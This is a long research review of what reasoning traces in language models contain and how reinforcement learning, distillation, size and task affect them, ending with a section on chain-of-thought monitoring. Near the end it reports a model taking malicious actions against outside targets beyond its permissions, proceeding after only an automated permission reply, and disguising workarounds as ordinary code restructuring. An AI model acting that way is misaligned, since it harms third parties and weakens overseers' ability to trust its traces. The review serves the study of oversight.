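Reinforcement learning usually gets the credit when a model explores alternatives and checks its work. The evidence comes from three comparisons that support different conclusions:

- Researchers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in one training run. If only reinforcement learning took place between two checkpoints, it caused the difference.
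- They can run the same model with its thinking mode on and off. This shows what the mode does. It can't isolate reinforcement learning, because both modes use the same weights.
- They can compare an ordinary model with a distilled one, which developers have fine-tuned on a reasoning model's traces. This shows what a model can pick up by imitation.

### Thinking mode and distillation

Li and colleagues' ThinkARM data include one model with and without thinking mode, as well as an ordinary chat model and a distilled model with the same architecture. The table gives the percentage of tokens in each episode.

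| Episode | Qwen-3-32B, thinking off | Qwen-3-32B, thinking on | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-32B distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | 65.76 | 36.86 | 45.62 | 36.49 |
| Analyze | 13.03 | 25.58 | 22.78 | 25.23 |
| Explore | 0.97 | 11.56 | 0.88 | 10.94 |
| Verify | 3.42 | 10.54 | 3.39 | 10.67 |
| Plan | 6.82 | 7.79 | 13.58 | 4.75 |
| Monitor | 0.30 | 1.76 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| Average tokens | 2,649 | 12,931 | 700 | 9,598 |

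In thinking mode, implementation grows from 1,742 tokens to 4,767, but its share of the output nearly halves because the whole output becomes almost five times as long. Of the roughly 10,300 tokens that thinking mode adds, 29% are implementation, 29% analysis, 14% exploration and 12% verification. More than half of the added text is ordinary inference (implementation and analysis), although exploration grows by the largest factor, from 26 tokens to 1,495.

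Even without further training, the mix depends heavily on which part of the output a model is writing. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models' traces with the final answers that the same weights then produced, and found that short loops, such as exploration followed by monitoring, best distinguished the two.

The distilled model has almost the same mix as Qwen-3-32B in thinking mode. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's outputs, without using reinforcement learning on it. A model can therefore acquire the mix by copying text. It may also copy passages that R1 didn't need, so frequent checking in a distilled model is weak evidence that checking helps it.

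Distillation might also change how closely the text tracks the model's internal commitment. Li and colleagues' study of internal commitment pairs three Qwen2.5 chat models with models distilled from R1. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps, their term for text that continues after commitment, made up 57.6% of detected mismatches in the chat model and 37.4% in the distilled one. Confident contradictions between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

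These are shares of mismatches, though, not of the whole trace. If only contradictions had become more common, the share of confabulated steps would still have fallen to about 44%. At 7 billion parameters, that share rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.9%.

MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, may also distort the comparison. The signal and the text matched on 89.7% of its steps in the 32-billion-parameter chat model and 23.1% in the distilled one. Over the other six benchmarks, the average drop was about one percentage point. All nine models in the study have match rates either above 89% or below 26% on MMLU-Pro, which looks more like a quirk of the method than a difference in reasoning. The chat models also had their own fine-tuning, so these pairs don't show one model before and after distillation.

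### Habits the model already has

Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. It already checked results and backtracked before training, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Llama had apparently improved less at first because it lacked these habits, which reinforcement learning alone had not supplied.

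This fits two earlier findings. Base models already contain the internal direction behind backtracking, and in Kou and colleagues' training runs, models that hardly ever wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning rarely began writing it.

The training algorithm helps to explain this. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, compares several attempts at the same problem. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what this does to any feature F of an attempt, such as containing the word "wait". If we ignore some details of the algorithm, the pressure on F has the same sign as

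(share of correct attempts with F) − (share of incorrect attempts with F).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and "wait" appears in 3 of those 4 and in 6 of the other 12. Its rate is 0.75 in correct attempts and 0.50 in incorrect ones, a difference of 0.25, so training makes the word more common. Training neither encourages nor discourages a feature that appears in none of the attempts.

The same formula suggests why narration can survive training. A sentence with no effect on the answer should appear about equally often in correct and incorrect attempts, so its credit and blame roughly cancel. There is then no pressure to remove it unless the training also penalises length.

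Reinforcement learning can quickly amplify a model's existing habits. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a variant that learns only from failed attempts. Each update makes the text of a failed attempt less likely when the question is removed from the input. After 20 updates, the model wrote 14.89 times as many transitions, or switches in its line of thought, and 6.54 times as many reflections as before. These increases were far larger than those after 25 updates of standard reinforcement learning.

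This training did not reward reflection directly. Making failed solutions less likely leaves more probability for other continuations, many of which apparently contain a doubt or an alternative. The figures are counts, and the outputs also became much longer, so the shares of the text must have grown by less than the counts did.

Qwen3-4B, the starting point, is a released model that can already write long traces in its thinking mode, and its initial score of 23.1% on AIME 2024 suggests that the mode was off. The training may only have brought back a style the model could already produce. The outputs eventually became long enough to hinder further training, so Tan and colleagues use the method only for an early phase and then switch to standard reinforcement learning. On six mathematics tests, this combination averaged 57.5% accuracy, against 55.8% for standard training alone.

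### Wider search and merged steps

When a model is pretrained on ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour that appears after reinforcement learning is new, because nobody knows everything the pretraining data contained. Two studies avoid this problem by training models from scratch on artificial tasks where a program can check every step.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on traces that list possible continuations of a position, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. The traces consist only of moves, so the researchers could reconstruct each one as a tree.

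In two training runs, with models of 20 and 50 million parameters, the trees grew wider during reinforcement learning, with more alternatives at each position, but the longest line stayed about the same length. The fine-tuning traces were already lists of alternatives, which may have made width easier to add than depth. The proposed moves improved, and the models more often chose the best move they had considered, but they still did poorly on problems whose solutions needed more than five moves.

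Shen and colleagues also tested whether training merely sharpens existing preferences. If it did so uniformly, the probability of each move would follow

P_after(move) ∝ P_before(move)^α,

with the same exponent α > 1 in every position. This fitted the data only moderately well, and the best exponent varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong favourite.

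Abdulsalam and colleagues found stronger evidence of something new. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, for example by contracting "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit within that limit.

The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps, for example by contracting "bae" directly to "a". Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500.

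The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. The model copies everything in those attempts, including invalid shortcuts that happened to end on the right letter. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than reinforcement learning, in which the model also learns from its failures.

Merged steps also depended on pretraining, emerging reliably only when the data contained long enough runs of consecutive contractions. Data with a similar proportion of contractions but less chaining was not enough.

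The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved problems too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid merged step. On 7 of the 9 circuits tested, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had never required.

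Abdulsalam and colleagues present this as evidence against a view they attribute to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. Their results suggest that it can combine familiar parts into steps the model almost never wrote before. But none of these studies shows it introducing a whole kind of text, such as checking, into a model that never produced any. It is therefore better supported that reinforcement learning changes the mix of categories by selecting among the model's existing habits. Merging steps would also affect the mix, since it expresses the same inference in less text.

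### When training rewards brevity

The 256-token limit rewarded brevity indirectly. The three ThinkARM models trained to write shorter traces faced more explicit pressure on length. The paper compares them with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. L1's training started from a version of that model that had already had further reinforcement learning, so its comparison isn't strictly before-and-after. There is also no control run with the same training but no pressure on length. The table shows the percentage by which each model's token count was lower than the distilled model's.

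| Episode | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 85 | 70 | 53 |
| Analyze | 83 | 68 | 44 |
| Implement | 76 | 53 | 42 |
| Explore | 72 | 67 | 64 |
| Plan | 65 | 50 | 40 |
| All text | 75 | 59 | 46 |

Verification shrank more than the text as a whole under all three methods, and Li and colleagues conclude that the methods selectively suppress evaluation. But analysis shrank almost as much as verification under L1 and ThinkPrune, and Arora and Zanette's method cut exploration the most. Planning was the best preserved of these five types.

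The paper also reports that L1 removed many loops in which analysis and verification alternate. But short traces have less room for any such pattern. The method that shortened traces most also removed the most loops by this measure, and the one that shortened them least removed the fewest.

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, shortened traces without rewarding brevity at all. They stopped a model's traces just before the word "Wait", forced an answer and calculated the model's confidence in it as

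c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the answer's n tokens. They then fine-tuned the model to state this confidence as a percentage when prompted. The training signal covered only the percentage, and in normal use nobody asks for it.

Even so, four models wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with little change in accuracy. The information in the labels seems to matter, because shuffling the confidence values between training examples left one model's traces the same length and made another's 4% longer.

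To see what had disappeared, they labelled traces on AIME 2025 with ThinkARM's categories and measured the total change in shares:

D = ½ × Σ |share after − share before|.

Confidence training barely changed the mix. L1, ThinkPrune and a method that fine-tunes models on their own concise solutions changed it substantially, as expected from ThinkARM. Applying the same formula to ThinkARM's figures gives a D of about 14% for L1, 12% for ThinkPrune and 6% for Arora and Zanette's method. With thinking mode on, Qwen-3-32B has a D of about 33%.

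The two studies therefore don't conflict. Part of the difference may come from the size of the cuts, since removing 10% to 19% of a trace can change the shares less than removing 75% can. But verification makes up only about a tenth of the text in ThinkARM's reasoning models, so even an 11% cut could have removed nearly all of it. Verification also tends to come late in a trace. If the models had stopped earlier, verification's share should have fallen, so they probably trimmed text throughout.

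This analysis relies on a small classifier whose only input is a sentence and the one before it. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels at a kappa of 0.754, which is enough agreement to detect large shifts, though small ones could be blurred.

### Language drift

Reinforcement learning can also change the wording within each category. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language drift, the development of wording that human readers find strange or can't follow. They define it as

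drift(M) = average over prompts x of D(human text given x ‖ M's output given x),

where D is the KL divergence. They prove that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers allows unlimited drift, because the reward is the same whatever the trace says. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples keeps drift below a finite limit.

They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. This theorem is weaker evidence about readability than it seems, because the output in the definition of drift includes the answer. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that never did would have infinite drift, even if it wrote exactly like the people who answered correctly.

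Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the wording of the trace need not change. They argue that if a model writes a typical human trace and then correctly answers a problem most people fail, the words would have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write like the few people who succeed.

Their experiments show that drift occurs. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, both by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on written solutions, with five runs of each. They then gave three other small models part of a trace, without the question, and had them predict which answer the trace would reach.

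For Llama and Gemma, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from fine-tuning, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to learn something new.

With only three models, other differences between the model families could explain the result. The fine-tuned models had also learned from standard solutions to a well-known test, whose style was probably easy for the reading models to predict.

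For Llama and Gemma, models from different reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at reading each other than fine-tuned models were. The runs seem to have diverged, although all runs of a given model started from the same weights.

The drift in these small models is mild, but it affects how one would label their sentences. In one problem, Lily makes 50 friends, Amy makes 20 more, and the task is to find how many they have together. A Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning correctly gives Amy 70 friends. It then writes that Lily's total is 50 + 50 = 100 and that together they have 100 + 20 = 120. The answer is right, but Lily's total is 50, not 100. Some of the Llama examples restate each given quantity in a stock phrase, such as "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8." If these examples are typical, training increased restatement, but Sullivan and Koller offer them only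 as anecdotes.

They also checked whether the models still used their traces. In nearly all runs, including all those with reinforcement learning, the probability of the final answer rose as the model saw more of its trace. The exception was a group of fine-tuned Gemma checkpoints. When the researchers replaced the trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell for every model, by 0.69 in one of the Llama runs with reinforcement learning.

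Some of that fall probably comes from models copying the other question's result. Still, the trace's content clearly mattered, so it was not merely filler for these models. Strange wording is therefore not a sign of narration. In the Gemma trace, the sentence about Lily's total is false as written, but 100 seems to be a running total that leads to the right answer.

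## How the mix varies with model size and task

Small and large reasoning models write traces with about the same mix of planning, inference and checking. They differ more in how early they settle on an answer, and therefore in how much of the trace they need to reach it. The task also affects how early a model settles, and it changes the mix itself.

### Similar labels at every size

Li and colleagues' ThinkARM data include three models of different sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives the percentage of tokens in each episode, with R1 for comparison.

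| Episode | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | R1, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | 34.39 | 36.47 | 36.49 | 36.35 |
| Analyze | 26.93 | 25.82 | 25.23 | 30.75 |
| Explore | 13.23 | 12.24 | 10.94 | 9.21 |
| Verify | 11.43 | 11.97 | 10.67 | 10.16 |
| Plan | 4.20 | 4.44 | 4.75 | 5.67 |
| Read | 4.18 | 3.80 | 3.12 | 3.47 |
| Answer | 3.80 | 3.40 | 6.85 | 2.86 |
| Monitor | 1.84 | 1.86 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
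| Average tokens | 9,897 | 8,831 | 9,598 | 9,250 |

The shares change by about 6% in total between the smallest and largest distilled models, compared with about 33% from turning on Qwen-3-32B's thinking mode. Exploration falls steadily with model size and planning rises slightly, but these differences are a few points at most.

All three distilled models learned by copying R1, so the table may only show that a model of any size can copy its style. Lee and colleagues provide a comparison without this problem. For each model, they counted how often each kind of step leads to each other kind through each type of edge. They then compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

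JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and D is the KL divergence. Identical distributions give 0. The divergence between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, was 0.083. Between the reasoning models built on them, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, it was only 0.010, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as QwQ and comes from a different developer.

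### Larger models settle earlier

Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test. At the start of the trace, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted the final answer barely better than chance, and most of its improvement came in the second half. The probes for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed similarly to one another, and their accuracy stayed flat before rising late. R1's probe reached high accuracy quickly and then levelled off, so more of R1's text comes after the probe can identify its answer.

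The gap between the probe and the monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, especially in the first half of the trace. But R1's gap closed faster, so R1 seems to reveal its early answer sooner than smaller models do.

This evidence about size is weaker than it looks, because the big change comes between the distilled models and R1, which was also trained differently. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters made little difference. For the distilled models, forced answering didn't improve over the course of the trace as the probe did, so the two methods give different estimates of when small models settle on an answer. Boppana and colleagues also had to leave out GPQA-Diamond, because it was so hard for the smaller models that their answers collapsed onto particular options.

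Du and colleagues measured something that sounds similar. They call a step "high" if at least 32 of 50 continuations from that point reach the answer in question, and they sort responses into six patterns:

- High throughout: every step is high.
- Gradual climb: the response starts low and ends high, with no single step responsible for half of the rise.
- Sudden climb: the same, but one step accounts for at least half of the rise.
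- Dip and recover: the first and last steps are high, but some step between them isn't.
- Reached high but ends low: the model loses a position from which it would probably have succeeded.
- Never high: no step is high.

With thinking mode off, the share of responses that were "high throughout" for the correct answer rose from 25% for Qwen3-1.7B to 39% for Qwen3-8B. Nearly all of the increase came from responses that would otherwise have been "never high". Midway recoveries did not become more common.

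Thinking mode had a larger effect, raising the share for Qwen3-1.7B from 24% to 61%. The 61% excludes responses with more than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total and probably came mostly from hard problems. Even if none of those had been high throughout, the share would still have been about 50%.

However, a high starting chance of success is different from early commitment, because it is estimated from continuations that include all of the model's later work. Boppana and colleagues' result suggests that a large model more often has the answer before it writes anything, while Du and colleagues' result shows that a larger model more reliably reaches the correct answer by the end. Both would make turning points rarer, but only early commitment suggests that the text was unnecessary.

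Incorrect responses differ in that few were headed for their final answer from the first step onward, only 1% to 3% with thinking mode off and 12.4% with it on. Most errors therefore arose during the response. Without thinking mode, they arose suddenly (48% to 56%) somewhat more often than gradually (39% to 46%), and the type of step most likely to be decisive was the statement of the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that these models often invent a wrong answer at the end.

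### Why larger models can still have fewer decorative steps

Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on MATH and found that the larger ones generally had fewer decorative steps, meaning steps with a True-Thinking Score near zero. We might expect the opposite if larger models settle on an answer earlier. The trend wasn't steady, since the very large Kimi-K2.6 had more decorative steps than Nemotron3-Super-120B.

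Part of the conflict may arise because the score is biased against steps that come before the model can give its answer. A small model that settles on its answer late has more of these steps, and they get low scores even if the model later uses them.

The models also come from different developers, so they differ in how they write their reasoning as well as in size. A model that repeats a finished check five times will have a larger share of decorative steps than one that repeats it once, whatever their sizes.

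### Deleting sentences from frontier models' responses

Most tests of causal importance need control over the model's text or access to its internals. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler test that works through an ordinary paid interface, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. They tested 16 models, including closed ones, on up to six tasks: sentiment in reviews, school arithmetic (GSM8K), news topics, medicine, common sense and science. The test works as follows:

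1. They ask the model to think step by step, and split its response into sentences.
2. They delete one sentence, show the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer.
3. They show the model the question and a single sentence. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer on their own.
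4. They shuffle the sentences three times and check whether the answer changes.

The overall score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If two of six sentences are necessary and one is sufficient, the score is 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28.

They also measured how much step-by-step text raised accuracy, and used this gain together with necessity to define three modes. In genuine reasoning, the text raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. In scaffolding, the accuracy gain is also above 20 points, but necessity is 20% or less. In decoration, neither is above its threshold. Of 22 combinations of model and task, they classified seven as genuine reasoning, six as scaffolding and nine as decoration. No combination had necessity above 20% without an accuracy gain above 20 points.

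The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Sentiment, necessity | Sentiment, sufficiency | Arithmetic, necessity | Arithmetic, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
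| R1-distilled, 32 billion | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| Six small models, 0.8 to 8 billion (average) | 8 | 76 | 55 | 14 |

In arithmetic, deleting a sentence changed the small models' answers 55% of the time, but those of most large general-purpose models less than 11% of the time. We would expect this if large models can work out a missing step themselves. In the 66666 problem, if "6 is 0110 in four bits" is deleted, a strong model can still reach 19, while a weak one may go back to 20. Even small models can judge sentiment directly from a review, and on that task deleting a sentence changed their answers only 8% of the time.

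Basu and Chakraborty argue that necessity depends on training rather than model size. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B both use 10 billion parameters per token, yet their necessity on sentiment was 37% and 0%. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model also scored far above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. They attribute these differences to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Their grouping of models can't support that conclusion, because the R1 models they tested are distilled versions that DeepSeek trained by imitation alone, and they count GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, as general-purpose.

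Some of the figures are also hard to believe. With only two sentiment labels, guessing would recover the original about half the time, yet o4-mini recovered it 1.6% of the time when given the whole review. Most of these tests probably returned no readable answer, which the scoring would count as a changed answer. Kimi-K2.5 likewise scored 3% on sentiment when asked for the label directly, and 0% when Basu and Chakraborty tried stricter prompts. A model that couldn't judge sentiment would still be right about half the time, so these scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that the model can't answer without reasoning.

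The researchers did find one such error, in a program that misread Claude's answers on news topics. Correcting it lowered measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. If a fixed share f of tests fails regardless of which sentences the model sees, and the rest return the original answer, then necessity will be f and sufficiency 1 − f, which add up to 100%. In arithmetic, the two add up to between 89% and 100% for 12 of the 13 individual models. Real chains of reasoning can also produce such totals, so the test can't easily distinguish a model that needs every sentence from one whose answers went missing.

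It is also unclear how much of this text is a reasoning trace. GPT-OSS-120B normally writes a trace before its answer, but its response to many of the medical questions was a single letter. The sentences in its other responses therefore seem to come from the explanation it gives the user. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw traces, and a model with hidden traces may write a new one each time someone repeats the question.

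### Redundant reasoning

Deleting one sentence at a time would miss redundant reasoning even with perfect data, as other tests of single steps do. If the decimal conversion and the leading-zero argument in the 66666 trace are each enough to reach 19, every sentence has a necessity of zero, although deleting both arguments might change the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty respond with a bound. If a response contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting one sentence should disrupt at most one of them, so

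necessity ≤ 1/k.

GPT-5.4's 0.1% necessity on sentiment implies at most 1,000 routes, because the inequality gives k ≤ 1/necessity, where k is the number of routes. The paper reverses this bound when it argues that the figure would require an absurd 1,000 routes or more. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero. The low figure does show that GPT-5.4 didn't depend on any single sentence in its trace, and on sentiment the review itself is probably all it needs.

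The sufficiency test has a related weakness, because a sentence that merely states the answer will pass it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) addresses this by testing each step alone and removing those that give away the answer before looking for a small set of steps that is sufficient.

### Recall and conflicting evidence

Differences between tasks often resemble differences between model sizes. Boppana and colleagues suggest that performativity rates were higher on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond because MMLU-Redux questions mainly require recall, while GPQA-Diamond questions need several connected steps.

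However, GPQA-Diamond is also harder, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of reasoning from the effect of difficulty. The smallest distilled model began near chance even on MMLU-Redux, much as R1 did on GPQA-Diamond. The mix seems to depend on how hard the question is for the particular model. A recall question can require deliberation if the model has only partly learned the fact.

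Basu and Chakraborty tried to isolate the effect of task structure with 400 artificial examples. Some were reviews with one telling word, and others were reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. A third set required combining three independent features, and a fourth required a chain of three or four calculations. The table gives necessity in percent.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
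|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Conflicting signals | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Several features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Chained arithmetic | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

They conclude that conflicting signals, rather than long chains, bring out genuine reasoning. The results for DeepSeek and Claude fit this, but GPT-OSS depended on its sentences most in arithmetic. MiniMax's 100% on reviews with one telling word looks like another error in reading the answers. A simple explanation for DeepSeek and Claude is that a mixed review leaves the model nearly undecided, so removing a sentence about either side can change its answer, whereas its answer on a plainly negative review stays negative whichever sentence is removed.

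### Easy and hard mathematics

Du and colleagues found a similar contrast within mathematics. With thinking mode off, responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did so less often. They take this to suggest that reasoning has more influence on hard problems.

Length may account for part of the difference. If each step has the same chance r of being consequential, the chance that a response of n steps contains at least one is

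1 − (1 − r)^n.

If each step independently has a 1.8% chance of mattering, the overall rate for Qwen3-1.7B, the chance that at least one step matters is about 20% in a 12-step response and 84% in a 100-step response. GSM8K responses typically have about a dozen steps, and responses to harder problems can have many more. Comparing the rates per step on each test would better show how much the average step matters.

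For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, the consequential steps on GSM8K occurred mainly in incorrect responses. The model is likely to be right from the start on an easy problem, so a correct solution doesn't need a consequential step. A wrong answer is unusual, so something in the text probably caused it. On the AIME, correct solutions also had consequential steps.

Kang and colleagues, who count the text after a first candidate answer as reflection, found that models reflect more on easier problems. A model reaches a candidate answer sooner on an easy problem and then has something to check. Hard problems don't always leave a smaller share of the trace after the answer settles, though. In Datta and colleagues' study, that share was highest on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the settled answers were wrong.

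### Mathematics, science and argument

Subject matter affects how a trace is organised more clearly than the choice of model does. Lee and colleagues compared the patterns of steps and edges in traces on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and 24 debate statements. They plotted each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset as a point on a map, with similar distributions close together. The points clustered mainly by subject rather than by model, even though two of the five models were not reasoning models.

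Each subject had its own typical pattern:

- In mathematics, one inference more often led directly to another, as in a long derivation.
- In science, a conclusion more often supported an earlier conclusion, which suggests that the model was checking a whole solution.
- In debate, one plan more often led to the next, because the model listed several arguments in turn.

The pattern for science may exaggerate the amount of checking. Lee and colleagues' rules connect every conclusion to all earlier conclusions on the same question, so a trace that states the same answer four times gets six "support" edges, one for each pair. On a multiple-choice question, a model can easily repeat "so it must be B" without working through the problem again.

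Traces varied much more in length than in how densely their steps were connected. QwQ-32B's graphs for AIME problems averaged 455.6 steps, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B's graphs for debate statements averaged 29.2. But every combination of model and task had between 1.3 and 2.0 edges per step. Longer traces apparently contain more small steps of the same kind, each building on one or two earlier ones.

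### Agents and long tasks

A coding agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, for example to edit a file or run a test. Some of its text may only report what it has already done. A single sentence can also combine a report with a plan, as in "The tests pass now, so I will update the documentation."

Datta et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both found that models can decide early whether to call a tool or which one to use. This is weak evidence about coding agents, because each experiment concerned one decision, while an agent may make hundreds that depend on the results of earlier ones.

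Sentence deletion would be especially misleading for agents. Deleting an agent's description of a file edit leaves the edited file in place, and the agent can read it again. The file is another copy of the information, like the repeated 419,430 in the 66666 trace. The description could also look useless right after the edit but become important much later, when the agent needs to remember why it made the change.

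Resampling would be a better test. Researchers could save the files just after a tool call, have the agent continue from there many times with different text, and compare its next actions as well as the final result. If the actions stayed the same whatever the agent wrote, the text would probably be narration. Each continuation would have to run its tools on a separate copy of the files, so the experiment would take much more computing than resampling a mathematics trace.

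## What each kind of text tells a monitor

A monitor is usually used to find out what the model intends to do, why it chose an answer or action, how sure it is, or whether it has made a mistake. No published study appears to have scored monitors separately on planning, self-talk and the other kinds of text in a trace, so conclusions about each kind have to come from experiments with other aims.

A monitor needs text that carries information about an agent's behaviour, whether or not the text helped produce that behaviour. If an agent has already decided to delete a backup when it writes "I will delete the backup now", the sentence is narration, but a monitor can act on it. A row of dots that a model computes over is deliberation, but it gives a monitor no information.

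### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect relevant behaviour from the trace, so it depends on the behaviour and the monitor as well as on the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model that came out in September, uses a set of tests by Guan and colleagues. One model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did:

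- In intervention tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In process tests, a problem has only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

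OpenAI summarises the results as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.64.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proxy that is easier to measure. A language model reads the trace behind a correct answer to a hard question and scores it from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether the user could follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. For five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, average legibility was 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum and average coverage was 95.3% to 99.4%. The scores fell, as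 they should, when the researchers encoded the text or removed steps.

High coverage shows that the trace contains a sufficient argument, but not that the model used it. A trace written entirely after the model had committed to an answer could get the highest score. The scores also leave out wrong answers, which are what a monitor looking for mistakes most needs to catch.

### Plans and intentions

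Planning is the obvious place to look for a model's intentions because it describes what the model will do next. It is most useful when the model's actions are ambiguous. OpenAI points out that if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it couldn't do better or chose not to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) read Astra's raw traces from simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions were silent on internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs where this behaviour was especially likely, Astra considered what the task allowed in every trace and often went ahead anyway. Sometimes it asked the user for permission, received only an automated message and proceeded, in some cases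 after noting in the trace that the message was automated.

Astra's actions alone would not have shown a monitor that Astra had recognised the message as automated. But a monitor that treated "this may be out of scope" as reassuring would often have been wrong. The traces also frequently mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected what Astra did. A trace can therefore list several considerations without showing which one determined the model's action.

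The wording of a plan can also make an action sound more acceptable than it is. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more openly called it a way around the constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, a habit of justifying convenient choices, which training might strengthen. But it attributes most of the difference in scores on this test to where the monitor drew the line, and only part to Astra's wording.

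### Inferences and errors

A monitor can check the claims in a calculation or argument, so substantive inference should be the best guide to whether the model has made a mistake. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors do this. Three frontier models wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions, in numbered steps. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions, and language models reviewed all of them, to find the first false step. The lead author settled disagreements. The review found 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the steps. The models wrote these solutions on request, so they are probably tidier than raw traces.

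Eight models then acted as monitors, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions. Without the correct answer to compare against, their balanced accuracy averaged 63.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones cleared, so chance is 50%. The best monitor, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 84.4%. On average, monitors named the exact first false step in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. Experts find this hard too. When the physicists and the reviewing models both found an error in a solution, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time.

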